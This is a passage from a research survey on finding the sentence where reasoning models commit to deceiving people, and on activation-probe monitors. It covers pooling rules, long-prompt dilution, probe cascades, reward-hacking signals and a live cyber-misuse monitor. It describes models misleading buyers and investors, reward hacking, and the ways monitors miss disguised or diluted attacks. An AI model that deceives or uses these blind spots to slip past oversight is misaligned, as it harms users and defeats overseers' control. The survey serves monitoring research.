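The researcher should fix the rule before seeing the results, including the threshold, the layer, the positions and the strength of any intervention. Otherwise, it is too easy to pick the layer where the answer appears earliest or the strength that changes the most answers. Han and colleagues set their rules in advance and had to discard some of their own experiments as a result. Zhang and colleagues' tuned live rules are credible because they chose them without using the test traces.

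## Locating the sentence at which a model commits to deceiving

Most of the experiments so far looked for the point where a model settles on an answer. Safety monitoring also has to deal with a model's choices about how to treat people, such as whether to mislead a customer. In May 2026, Merrill and Srivastava used resampling to locate that kind of choice in 100,000 traces from four reasoning models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1.

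### Five settings where deception pays

In each setting, the model knows something that the other party doesn't, and it can gain by misleading them.

| Setting | The model's role | What counts as deception |
|---|---|---|
| Bluff | Card player who puts cards face down and announces their rank | Any of the cards has a different rank |
| Maze Guide | Guide who sees the whole maze and earns more the longer an explorer stays in it | The recommended direction is not on a shortest route |
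| Investment Advisor | Adviser who earns commission on the product an investor buys | Recommending the product with the highest commission, which is also the worst for the investor |
| Car Sales | Seller who knows the car's defects | Concealing the defect that the buyer asks about |
| Offer Negotiation | Job candidate who has received a written offer | Claiming a better offer that doesn't exist |

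A program labels each action by comparing it with the true state of the game or sale, so nobody has to judge whether a text is deceptive. That made it practical to label 50 continuations from each of about 1.46 million prefixes.

However, the true state doesn't show whether a model knew its statement was false, which Anthropic notes on its Alignment Science Blog is necessary for a lie. A card player that misreads its own hand and announces the wrong rank still counts as deceptive. The problem is greatest in Maze Guide, where any poor route counts as deception. Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that this confuses bad navigation with deceptive intent. The guide's prompt lists the shortest directions, so an honest guide only has to copy one, but a small model can get even that wrong.

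No prompt asks the model to deceive, though some come close. The maze guide's stated goal is to earn more by keeping the explorer in the maze longer, and the seller must choose between two actions whose names refer to disclosing and concealing the issue. The results are therefore better evidence of how a model chooses between honesty and deception than of how often it would deceive in ordinary use.

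For each starting situation, the researchers sampled several traces and kept one that ended honestly and one that ended in deception. This excludes situations in which the model does the same thing every time. So the prompt alone never fully determines the outcome in this collection, though it can make one outcome much more likely.

### Searching a trace without testing every sentence

The deception rate at a prefix is the share of its 50 continuations that end in a deceptive action. Measuring it after every sentence would have taken several times as much computation, so the researchers measured 14 or 15 prefixes per trace and chose them in two stages.

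The first stage is a binary search for the earliest prefix with a deception rate above 50%. In a deceptive trace of 64 sentences, it might start with the prefix that ends at sentence 32. If the rate there is above 50%, the search continues in the first half, and otherwise in the second. Each test halves the remaining stretch, so six tests are enough to reach a single sentence. The second stage takes the prefixes already measured, finds the neighbouring pair with the largest rise in deception rate, and tests the prefix midway between them. It does this eight times, which narrows down the location of a sudden jump and leaves flat stretches mostly untested.

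The binary search finds the earliest crossing only if the rate stays above 50% after first passing it. Suppose the rate rises above 50% at sentence 10, falls back at sentence 20 and rises again at sentence 45. The test at sentence 32 gives a low rate, so the search moves to the second half and finds sentence 45. The refinement probably won't correct this, because the rates at the start and at sentence 32 are both low and nothing indicates a rise between them. This kind of error makes the decision look later than it was.

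Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a similar search for single tokens that change a model's chance of success. According to the report, the search finds all such tokens only if that chance moves almost entirely in one direction. This condition often isn't met. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) resampled correct solutions to competition mathematics problems. The chance of success rose steadily, without a marked fall, in only 15 to 45% of these solutions, depending on the model.

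Deceptive traces may be even less steady. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after each sentence while models reasoned about moral dilemmas. The forced answers changed more often in traces that ended in deception than in those that ended honestly. This makes the assumption behind the search doubtful, but it doesn't show that the search failed, because a forced answer can change while the outcome distribution stays the same.

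### How large a jump counts

Merrill and Srivastava call a sharp change in the deception rate a commitment juncture. For sentence *k*, they calculate

change(*k*) = deception rate after sentence *k* − deception rate after sentence *k* − 1.

A change above 0.3 is a deceptive juncture, and a change below −0.3 is an honest one. They chose 0.3 to exceed the noise from using only 50 continuations. With 50 continuations, the typical error of a measured rate, or standard error, is at most 0.071, which it reaches when the true rate is 50%. The change is the difference between two such rates, each with its own error, so its standard error is at most

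√(0.071² + 0.071²) ≈ 0.10.

A change of 0.3 is therefore about three standard errors in the worst case. If the true rate were 50% at both prefixes, a rise this large would appear by chance about once in 1,000 comparisons. Each trace has only about 14 prefixes, so chance can explain few of the junctures.

It can exaggerate smaller rises, though. A true rise from 40% to 60% will measure above 0.3 about 13% of the time. Small rises are also much more common than large ones (about two-thirds of the changes above 0.1 in the collection were below 0.2), so some of the junctures are probably smaller shifts that happened to measure high.

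Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, criticise fixed thresholds, including 0.3, for ignoring how noise varies. They studied falls in the chance of a correct answer and required

change > 0.1 + 1.645 × standard error.

With 50 continuations, this threshold would be about 0.26 near a rate of 50% and about 0.19 for a rise from 0% to 20%. The fixed threshold is therefore stricter, and misses some well-supported shifts near 0% and 100%.

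Merrill and Srivastava checked their sample size on 100 short traces, using 100 continuations at every prefix as a reference. Estimates from random subsets of 50 differed from the reference by 3.3 percentage points on average and recovered 94.4% of the large jumps to within one sentence. The subsets came from the same 100 continuations, which makes the agreement look better than it is. The average error against the true rate would be closer to 5 points.

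The sampling temperature is also uncertain, because the paper gives it as 0.7 in one place and 0.5 in another. Lower temperatures make continuations less random and more alike, so the decision can appear to come earlier in the trace.

A juncture can be reversible, despite the paper's title, *The Point of No Return*. A rise in the chance of deception from 10% to 45% qualifies, although most continuations remain honest. In Ko and colleagues' mathematics experiments, 32.4% of the traces with a sharp fall in the chance of success still reached the right answer. The chance of deception could also rise from 10% to 94% over three consecutive sentences, 28 points at a time, without any of them counting as a juncture.

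### Most deceptive traces have no juncture

The table shows how many traces had at least one juncture toward their outcome, and the average position of the first such juncture.

| Model | Deceptive traces with a juncture | Position in trace | Honest traces with a juncture | Position in trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 66.5% | 21.2% | 67.0% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 34.1% | 66.8% |
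| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 65.7% | 36.5% | 65.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 16.0% | 57.3% | 71.0% | 52.5% |

The share of deceptive traces with a juncture varied even more between settings, from 2.0% for Qwen-14B in Offer Negotiation to 81.8% for Qwen-7B in Maze Guide. The Maze Guide labels are doubtful, but excluding that setting only narrows the range across models from 16–58% to 16–52%, so those labels don't explain the overall pattern.

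The deception rate at the start of the trace could explain gpt-oss-20b's results more simply than a tendency to drift into deception but turn honest suddenly. If a situation starts with a deception rate of 85%, the rate can rise by only 15 points in a trace that ends in deception, but it has to fall by 85 in one that ends honestly. Both traces in a pair come from the same situation, so a high starting rate would produce many honest junctures and few deceptive ones. A low starting rate would produce the opposite pattern, which Qwen-7B shows.

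A deceptive trace without a juncture may therefore have been likely to end in deception from the start, its deception rate may have risen gradually, or the search may have missed a jump. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) separated the first two possibilities for mathematics problems by drawing 50 continuations after every step. When a small Qwen3 model in thinking mode gave a wrong answer, the chance of ending with that answer had climbed gradually in 59% of cases, climbed suddenly in 24% (one step accounted for at least half of the rise), and been high throughout in 12.4%.

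We can't assume the same proportions for deception, but gradual decisions are probably common there too. An alarm triggered by one decisive sentence is poorly suited to detecting them. An alarm triggered when the current deception rate passes a chosen level could still work, however slowly the rate rises. If the rate is high from the start, the best time to act is before the model starts reasoning.

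The average positions of 57 to 67% apply only to traces that contain a juncture, and the binary search may have shifted them later. The average also varied widely between settings. The first deceptive juncture came, on average, 47.5% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's Car Sales traces and 80.7% of the way through Qwen-14B's Offer Negotiation traces.

Merrill and Srivastava propose rewriting the juncture sentence and letting the model resume, which would help less than it seems to. If the deception rate jumps from 40% to 90% at that sentence, resuming just before it still leaves a 40% chance of deception.

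### Whether people recognise the decision

The researchers also tested whether the junctures make sense to human readers. In each of two studies, five online workers judged each of 100 examples. The first study used only traces that ended in deception and asked workers to predict the model's action. A majority of workers predicted deception in 26.1% of examples when the text stopped just before the juncture sentence, and in 78.7% when the sentence was included. In the remaining examples, a majority found the decision unclear.

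In the second study, workers marked the first sentence where the decision became clear or, in 34.2% of responses, chose "No clear decision yet". In 96.8% of the cases where a majority marked a sentence, it was the one that resampling had identified.

That last figure leaves out tied votes and examples where most workers saw no decision. Only about half of all individual responses marked the identified sentence. For Qwen-7B, a majority of workers saw no clear decision in 52% of examples, although resampling had found a sharp jump in all of them. The first study also didn't test adding a different sentence, which might have made the action clearer too. Still, a rise from 26.1% to 78.7% is large for one sentence, and the published examples often state the choice outright, so the text and the likely outcome seem to change together at these points.

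Text is less informative before the model states its choice. Yuan and colleagues cut the reasoning of Google's Gemma 3 27B just before any sentence that revealed its decision, then asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict the outcome. Gemini recognised 97% of the honest traces but only 53% of the deceptive ones. This was clearly better than guessing, because it called only 3% of the honest traces deceptive, though Yuan and colleagues describe the 53% as no better than chance.

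### Detecting a juncture in an unfamiliar setting

To detect junctures without resampling, Merrill and Srivastava trained classifiers on four settings and tested them on the fifth. Each classifier used information about the trace up to and including a sentence to predict whether that sentence was a juncture. The classifiers can therefore detect a juncture just after the model writes it, but not before.

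Some of the classifiers used attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens when it processes the current one. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head gives its own weight to every earlier token. One useful measure, which the paper calls grounding, compares the attention on the current sentence with the attention on earlier text:

grounding = current ÷ (current + earlier),

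where both quantities are averages per token. If the current sentence receives 0.03 per token and the earlier text 0.01, grounding is 0.75. The classifiers relied mostly on how such measures changed from one sentence to the next.

| Information used | AUROC for deceptive junctures, range across models |
|---|---|
| Words in the current sentence | 0.48–0.54 |
| Words in the whole prefix | 0.47–0.53 |
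| Activations at the last token | 0.65–0.71 |
| Attention | 0.64–0.73 |
| Attention and compressed activations | 0.70–0.76 |

The word features performed near chance because each setting has its own vocabulary. An adviser's decisive sentence is likely to mention commission, and a card player's to mention lying. The result shows that word counts don't transfer between settings, not that the text is uninformative, since the human readers usually understood the same sentences. A language model reading the trace would have been a fairer comparison.

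Even that might not have worked well. Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the steps that changed the result of a mathematics problem. Capable models beat a simple baseline but fell far short of what was possible. In one trace, two sentences both suggested checking for an error in the setup. The first did not change the likely answer, but the second raised the chance of the model's final answer from about 52% to 94%.

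The internal features may also respond to decisions in general. Honest junctures were almost as easy to detect, with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.73 from the same combination of features. A general response to decisions could explain why the classifiers transfer, since concluding sentences may look alike in any setting, whereas *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites evidence that models represent different forms of deception differently. A monitor for deception would need to distinguish deceptive junctures from honest ones. The classifiers also depend on varied training data. Trained on a single setting, the same combination reached only 0.65 to 0.71.

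### What an AUROC of 0.76 means for rare events

An AUROC of 0.76 means that a randomly chosen juncture outscores a randomly chosen ordinary sentence 76% of the time, however rare junctures are. But the share of alarms that are correct depends on how common junctures are. If each deceptive trace with a juncture has exactly one, deceptive junctures make up about 1.3% of the sentences in Qwen-7B's deceptive traces and about 0.4% of those in gpt-oss-20b's.

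Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 sentences, of which 100 are junctures. If the scores for junctures and other sentences follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.76 gives roughly these results:

| Share of ordinary sentences flagged | Junctures caught | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 55 | 1,980 | 3% |
| 10% | 38 | 990 | 4% |
| 5% | 25 | 495 | 5% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

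At the 5% setting, the detector would raise about two false alarms on average in a completely honest 43-sentence trace. The real results could be better or worse, because the researchers could label only the sentences they had measured, and their search had concentrated those around large changes. Either way, the detector is too inaccurate to block actions by itself, but it might help choose which traces get a more intensive check.

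Detectors with much higher AUROCs have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 that produced 12.2 false alerts for every correct one when attacks made up 2% of cases. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 18.9% of the falsified cases when its threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of neutral turns. When positive cases are rare, *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) recommends reporting both the share of alarms that are correct and the share of positive cases caught.

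### Testing the attention heads

To test whether attention heads help produce the deceptive sentence, Merrill and Srivastava compared two continuations of the same prefix, one with the original deceptive sentence and one with an honest alternative. They copied the activations of selected heads from the honest continuation into the deceptive one, then measured how much less probable each token of the deceptive sentence became on average. In the Bluff setting, they looked for the smallest set of heads that cut this probability by at least half. Depending on the model, the set contained 8 to 128 heads, or 0.8 to 8.3% of the total.

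The table shows the reductions when they used the same heads in other settings.

| Model | Selected heads, honest activations | Selected heads, unrelated deceptive activations | Random heads, honest activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 52.8% | 18.7% | 12.6% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 48.2% | 20.6% | 11.4% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 30.7% | 21.0% | 3.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77.3% | 69.1% | 28.8% |

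The middle column, the most informative control, uses activations from deceptive sentences in other traces, so any reduction there comes from disturbing the heads rather than from adding honest activations. For the two Qwen models, honest activations had a much larger effect than deceptive ones. For gpt-oss-20b, most of the 77.3% reduction also occurred with deceptive activations, so there is only weak evidence that its selected heads carry information about honesty.

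The measure also follows the probability of only one exact sentence, which can fall even if the model expresses the same deceptive plan in other words. Steering is a better test because the researchers let the model continue and then check what it does. They calculated the average difference between honest and deceptive activations in the selected heads, and added it while Qwen-7B generated its first 50 tokens after a prefix with a high deception rate. They used ten such prefixes from each setting. The deception rate fell in all five settings, from an average of 63.0% to 51.9%.

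The fall in deception shows that these heads can influence the model's action as well as its wording. But the model still deceived in about half of the continuations, and the test covered only 50 prefixes from one model. Merrill and Srivastava deliberately kept the steering brief, and they note that the model can commit to deception again once the steering stops. They expect stronger steering to reduce deception further. Stronger steering could also damage the model's reasoning, so a test of it would need to check that the model can still do its task.

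## Monitors that score every token

Probes need so little computation that a monitor can run one on every token as the model writes it. A long trace yields thousands of scores, which a pooling rule combines into one number that determines whether the monitor raises an alarm. A badly chosen rule can hide a decision that the probe detected.

Suppose a trace has 2,000 tokens. Ten of them, where the model settles on a harmful action, score 0.95, and the other 1,990 score 0.05. The mean is

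(10 × 0.95 + 1,990 × 0.05) ÷ 2,000 = 0.0545,

which is almost the same as the 0.05 of a trace with no decisive tokens. The maximum is 0.95, which no monitor would miss. But the maximum also picks up every stray error. If each harmless token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring above the alarm threshold, and tokens are independent, the chance of a false alarm on a harmless trace of 10,000 tokens is

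1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 = 63%.

Neighbouring tokens tend to get similar scores, so real errors cluster and affect fewer traces than independent errors would. Even so, a maximum rule needs an extremely reliable probe. If errors were independent, keeping false alarms to 1% of such traces would require an error rate of about one token in a million.

### Six pooling rules

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six rules. In the table, *s*(*t*) is the score at token *t* and *n* is the number of tokens. The last column applies each rule to the trace with ten decisive tokens.

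| Rule | Pooled score | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | *s*(*n*) | 0.05, unless the trace ends on a decisive token |
| Mean | sum of all *s*(*t*) ÷ *n* | 0.0545 |
| Maximum | largest *s*(*t*) | 0.95 |
| Maximum of rolling means | largest average over any *T* consecutive tokens | with *T* = 10, 0.95 if the ten tokens are consecutive and 0.14 if they are far apart |
| Softmax | sum of weight(*t*) × *s*(*t*), where weight(*t*) is proportional to exp(*s*(*t*) ÷ φ) | 0.93 with φ = 0.1 and 0.06 with φ = 1 |
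| Attention | the same sum, where weight(*t*) is proportional to exp(*q* · *h*(*t*)) | anywhere from 0.05 to 0.95, depending on *q* |

The weights in the last two rows add up to 1. Softmax pooling gives more weight to tokens with higher scores, and φ sets how much more. The rule behaves like the maximum when φ is small and like the mean when φ is large. Attention pooling, which Boppana and colleagues' probes use, learns its weights separately from the scores.

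McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B to detect high-stakes conversations, in which a bad answer could cause serious harm. They used training examples written by GPT-4o and tested the probes on six other datasets. Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best, and using only the last token did consistently badly. The mean may have avoided the problem in the dilution example because the stakes of a conversation usually depend on the whole text, and none of the texts was longer than about 4,000 tokens. The two maximum rules came close only on a set of medical dialogues, where a few specific words may reveal the stakes.

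Dilution still occurred within single prompts. One request asked for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona followed by instructions for harassing people in the street, and the harmless half lowered the score. Attention can also give too much weight to the wrong words. In a prompt about a signal jammer, the word "jammer" scored high, but the probe put most of its weight on "research" and "purposes" and classified the prompt as low-stakes. Single words also caused false alarms. A question about leaving through emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery counted as high-stakes until the researchers deleted "emergency".

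When the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of low-stakes texts, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. The probe used about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 16 billion for a language-model monitor with 8 billion parameters. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither is good enough to trigger action on users directly, and that probes are better used as a first filter.

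### Prompts with a million tokens

Google DeepMind encountered much more severe dilution while building probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained the probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, in which a harmful request sat before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code.

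| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| MultiMax, trained with attention weights | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| MultiMax, trained with maxima | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| MultiMax, trained with maxima, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Rolling means with attention | 3.03% | 1.23% |
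| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.06% | 0.7% |

Attention fails on long prompts because of how it weights tokens. In the earlier example, suppose *q* · *h* is 8 for each decisive token and 0 for the rest. Each decisive token then has about 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary one. With 2,000 tokens, the pooled score is 0.89. With 900,000 tokens, the ordinary ones together outweigh the decisive ones, and the score falls to 0.08. On long prompts, Kramár and colleagues report no false alarms and most attacks missed, which is the opposite of the "overtriggering" they say attention suffers from.

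MultiMax, one of their remedies, gives the probe several heads that each detect a different kind of evidence, takes each head's highest value anywhere in the prompt, and adds these values up. Adding harmless text can't lower these maximums. But more tokens and more heads give harmless text more chances to produce a high value, which probably explains why the version with 20 heads flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The researchers had also set all the thresholds on short prompts, and a threshold that suits the maximum of a few hundred values will often be too low for the maximum of a million.

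The rule selected for further study computes an attention-weighted average over every window of ten tokens and uses the highest average as the score. Averaging suppresses isolated errors, while the short window limits how much the surrounding text dilutes a brief signal. The rule performed nearly as well as the attention probe trained on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much to train. The differences between the top probes were within the noise, so it isn't clearly the best design.

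The selected probe also handled disguised attacks badly. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests as stories, the probe missed 42.46% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.65%. For conversations that turned harmful over several turns, the probe missed 26.25% and Flash missed 13.51%. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the two in a cascade, which uses the probe's verdict when its score is clearly low or clearly high and sends the remaining prompts to Flash. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower overall error than either method alone, although the error bars are wide. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use cascades that start with a probe.

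These probes judged only what users sent. Kramár and colleagues didn't test whether a monitor could raise an alarm partway through a model's response, though they did show that attention pooling could run live without storing earlier activations. After each token, the monitor needs only a small update:

new pooled score = old pooled score + *w* × (value of the current token − old pooled score).

For attention, *w* is the current token's exp(*q* · *h*) divided by the sum of exp(*q* · *h*) over all tokens so far. Setting *w* to 1/*n* in the same formula gives a running mean. In both cases *w* usually shrinks as the trace grows, so a decisive token at position 100,000 moves the score much less than the same token at position 100. A live monitor for long traces needs a *w* that doesn't shrink with length.

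### Isolated keywords

False alarms from single words are a particular problem in biology and chemistry, where researchers use many of the same terms as someone planning an attack. According to *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026), adding more harmless technical text to the training data doesn't remove the problem, because softmax and maximum pooling let a few high-scoring tokens decide the result.

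Their probe, released in April 2026, first averages the scores in every window of 16 consecutive tokens. During training, the score for a whole exchange is the average of its eight highest windows, so one high window isn't enough to give the exchange a high score. Training also penalises large variation in the scores of harmless exchanges, which discourages isolated spikes. The researchers exempted harmful exchanges because the evidence in them can be spread over separate passages, such as a request and a later elaboration.

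The windows overlap, so the eight highest can all contain the same token. If one token has a raw score of 40 and its neighbours have 0, each of the 16 windows that include it averages 2.5, and the probe could still fire on that token alone. Requiring several high-scoring windows is therefore not enough to prevent this, and the penalty has to help.

With false alarms fixed at 1%, the method caught 35.55% more harmful exchanges, in relative terms, than strong earlier probes designed for live use. If the earlier probes caught 60%, for example, the method would catch about 81%. It did slightly worse than the best existing probe on the general high-stakes conversations from McKenzie and colleagues. Those texts average about 300 tokens, compared with 3,000 for the biology and chemistry exchanges, and short texts have less room for repeated evidence.

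These three studies are good evidence about pooling but weak evidence that a probe can find a model's decisions. The purpose of a malware request is clear before the model has decided anything, so a probe can succeed by recognising the request. The agent in the invented example had an innocent task and chose on its own to edit the test, and evidence for that kind of decision may be fainter. Merrill and Srivastava's classifiers for deceptive junctures, for instance, reached an AUROC of at most 0.76 in an unfamiliar setting.

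### Predicting whether the model will comply

*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) came closer to studying the model's own decisions by predicting whether reasoning models would refuse harmful requests. The researchers cut each trace after every sentence, had the model write its response from there, and used an automatic judge to label the response safe or unsafe. A linear probe made the prediction from the activations at the end of the sentence. Because every request was harmful, the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising harm, although it could still learn which kinds of harmful request a model tends to accept.

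The text was often misleading. In one example, a model called the task illegal and wrote that it should not answer, then gave the instructions anyway. The researchers scored each method with F1, which combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of cases found. On the StrongReject benchmark, the probe for the 7-billion-parameter model s1.1-7B had an F1 of 0.69 for safe responses, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4.1-nano reading the text. In a smaller comparison of 60 examples, the probe also beat GPT-4.1 and computer science graduate students. Students who had studied labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they had picked up on irrelevant features such as length.

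The paper's claim that probes beat all text-based methods is too strong. On a measure that covers every possible threshold, a text classifier scored 0.61 and the probe 0.54 for a distilled Llama version of R1, and the two scored about the same for a distilled Qwen.

After 20 sentences, the probe could predict the safety of a response that the model wrote up to 50 sentences later. This agrees with *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, which found that very short prefixes largely determine whether the model refuses or complies. But the labels come from stopping the model and making it respond, so the study has the same weakness as other forced-answer experiments.

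### The shape of the curve

A live monitor can keep its scores as a curve over the trace instead of reducing them to one number, and a lasting rise may mean something different from a brief spike. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk et al., 2026) studies such curves in seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. It tries to predict whether a model's final response will be harmful, using activations from the prompt and the reasoning.

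Scores from single tokens were almost useless as a curve. They moved by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would switch its alarm on and off continually. Chrabąszcz and colleagues smoothed the curve by taking, for each feature the probe computes, the highest value so far:

pooled feature(*t*) = largest value of that feature at any token from 1 to *t*.

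The probe then calculates its score from the pooled features. This score can fall because some features count as evidence against harm, whereas a running maximum of the score itself could never fall.

Averaged over the models and four kinds of training data, the AUROC was 0.925 with maximum pooling, 0.913 with mean pooling and 0.720 with the last token alone. The abstract that Chrabąszcz and colleagues published for ICML 2026 states that mean pooling is close to random, but the revised paper no longer supports that. Whether a monitor pools over tokens matters more than which of the two pooling methods it uses.

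Next, they trained a second classifier on features of each curve, such as its trend, its variability and the level where it settled. This classifier helped most when the original probe transferred badly. In the 34 of 112 combinations of model, training data and test data where the probe's AUROC was below 0.70, the curve features raised it by 0.217 on average.

Part of such gains can come from correcting the probe rather than from the shape of the curve. For Gemma-4-12B, a probe trained on one dataset had an AUROC of 0.307 on another, Aegis. That is worse than guessing, and reversing the probe's ranking would give 0.693. The second classifier reached 0.933 after training on Aegis, where it could have learned that reversal. The remaining improvement, from 0.693 to 0.933, is still large.

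The useful part of the curve depended on the task. For harmful responses, predictions improved steadily as the classifier received more of the reasoning, and the level at the end of the curve was especially informative. For errors in mathematics, predictions were nearly at their best after 5% of the reasoning. A model has rarely made its mistake by then, so the early signal probably identifies problems the model finds hard. An alarm at that point may be useful, but it doesn't show where the answer went wrong.

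The text and the response differed in harmfulness in 3 to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. A probe would add most to a text-reading monitor in these mismatched cases. At a 5% false alarm rate on harmless cases, the pooled probe and the curve classifier each caught about 40% of the mismatches. The curve classifier did better in six of eight comparisons, but there were too few cases to establish an advantage.

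### Reward hacking early and late in a trace

Averages over a whole trace can also hide differences in timing between models. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (March 2026), Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao fine-tuned several versions of each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, varying the share of reward-hacking examples in the training data from 0 to 100%. They trained classifiers to distinguish the activations of the 0% version from those of the 100% version, scored every token, and averaged the scores in blocks of 64 tokens.

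According to the abstract, signals of hacking often emerge early and persist, but the curves differ a good deal between models. In Llama, the score started high and gradually fell, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. In Falcon, it rose late when only 5 or 10% of the training data was hacking, and was more even with larger shares. The patterns stayed much the same whether the model reasoned for 64 tokens or 512. A monitor that checked only the first hundred tokens would suit Llama but do badly on Qwen.

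It is unclear whether these curves track a decision to hack. The classifiers learned to distinguish versions of the model, so a high score may reflect a general change in activations that is present even when the model isn't hacking. Wilhelm and colleagues compared the monitor's labels with GPT-4o's judgments of the answers and found an F1 of 0.76 to 0.96 for the versions trained on some hacking. But the answers in that test had no written reasoning, and each received a single label, so the test can't confirm the timing of a decision. Resampling at the points where the curve rises or falls would be a much better check.

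### A live monitor for cyber misuse

In November 2026, Reflection AI described a monitor that runs inside the software serving its 501-billion-parameter model, Beam. Alfano, Stein and colleagues built it to detect both harmful requests and harmful help from the model while an agent works (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026).

At each token, the probe takes 5,120 activations from one layer and compresses them into 64 features. A small recurrent network then updates a running summary of 128 numbers, from which the probe computes its score. For each number in the summary, the update is

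new summary = old summary + *w* × (candidate from the current token − old summary).

This has the same form as running attention, but the network calculates *w* from the current token alone. A token the network has learned to treat as important can change the summary just as much at position 100,000 as at position 100. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, and each update takes the same computation however long the conversation gets.

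The training conversations are labelled in parts rather than as a whole. A language model divided them into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and judged each chunk using a long series of policy questions. It left a chunk unlabelled if the answers were inconclusive. This produced about 1.04 million labelled chunks from 52,387 conversations. A harmful chunk can include both a command and the reasoning that leads to it, so the probe isn't penalised for firing during the reasoning, before the command appears.

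To find out whether this extra labelling was worthwhile, the researchers trained otherwise identical probes with one label per chunk or one per trace. They used a version of the AUROC that counts only false-alarm rates up to 10%, rescaled so that guessing still scores 0.5. In one matched pair, the results were:

| Training labels | Locating harmful requests | Locating harmful help | Recognising harmful traces |
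|---|---|---|---|
| One per chunk | 0.900 | 0.863 | 0.947 |
| One per trace | 0.641 | 0.614 | 0.958 |

A probe trained on whole traces was slightly better at recognising a harmful trace but much worse at finding the harmful part. So a high score on whole traces is no evidence that the peaks in a probe's curve mark the right place. This also applies to Chrabąszcz and colleagues' curves, because their training labels covered whole texts or responses.

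#### Accuracy

The test set had 6,282 traces with a median length of about 19,200 tokens. Alfano and colleagues set the thresholds on separate data so that at most 5% of harmless traces would trigger any alarm. They compared the probe with an attention probe and with Kimi K3, a large language model that read each chunk and everything before it.

| | Recurrent probe | Attention probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
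| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 88.4% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.83% | 16.73% | 7.21% |
| Harmful traces caught | 94.1% | 93.0% | 92.6% |
| Harmless traces flagged | 5.44% | 6.02% | 5.85% |

The recurrent probe was only slightly better at catching harmful traces, and its main advantage was in locating the harm. Its lead of 20 percentage points over Kimi K3 in locating harm overstates the difference, because the probe also flagged more harmless chunks. The probe was also trained on labels made the same way as the test labels, while Kimi K3 had to apply a written policy in a single call. On isolated requests from another benchmark, Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe when false alarms had to be rare.

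Most false alarms on chunks came from traces that contained harm elsewhere. The probe flagged 21.0% of harmless chunks in those traces and 0.80% in entirely harmless ones. A probe that tracks the model's choice should stop flagging chunks once the model refuses a user's request for an attack. Some of the 21.0% may have kept a high score because of the earlier request. Others are probably labeling errors, since many of the flagged chunks looked harmful when the researchers read them.

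The monitor also stopped most attacks that had got past Beam's other defences. An automated attacker had succeeded in 1,282 of 15,507 attempts, or 8.27%. When the researchers replayed the successful attempts, the probe flagged 1,171 before Beam's answer began and another 24 during it, reducing the success rate to 0.56%. The attacker had never faced the probe, so it had no chance to adapt.

#### Delay

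The 94.1% detection rate doesn't measure whether harmful traces were caught in time, so the researchers compared the position of the first alarm in each of the 2,828 harmful traces with that of the first harmful chunk.

| First alarm | Traces | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first harmful chunk | 279 | 10% |
| During it | 1,586 | 56% |
| After it | 795 | 28% |
| Never | 168 | 6% |

By the end of the first harmful chunk, the monitor had raised an alarm in 66% of traces. It therefore flagged at most 66% of first harmful chunks, although it caught 93.1% of harmful chunks overall. The average harmful trace contains nearly nine harmful chunks, and later ones are probably easier to recognise because more of the plan is visible. The 66% figure is more relevant for a monitor that has to prevent the first harmful action.

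Some alarms before the first harmful chunk may be false alarms that happened to fall in a harmful trace. Others may be real early warnings, or responses to harm that the labels missed. Chunks are also too coarse to measure the delay in tokens.

#### Cost

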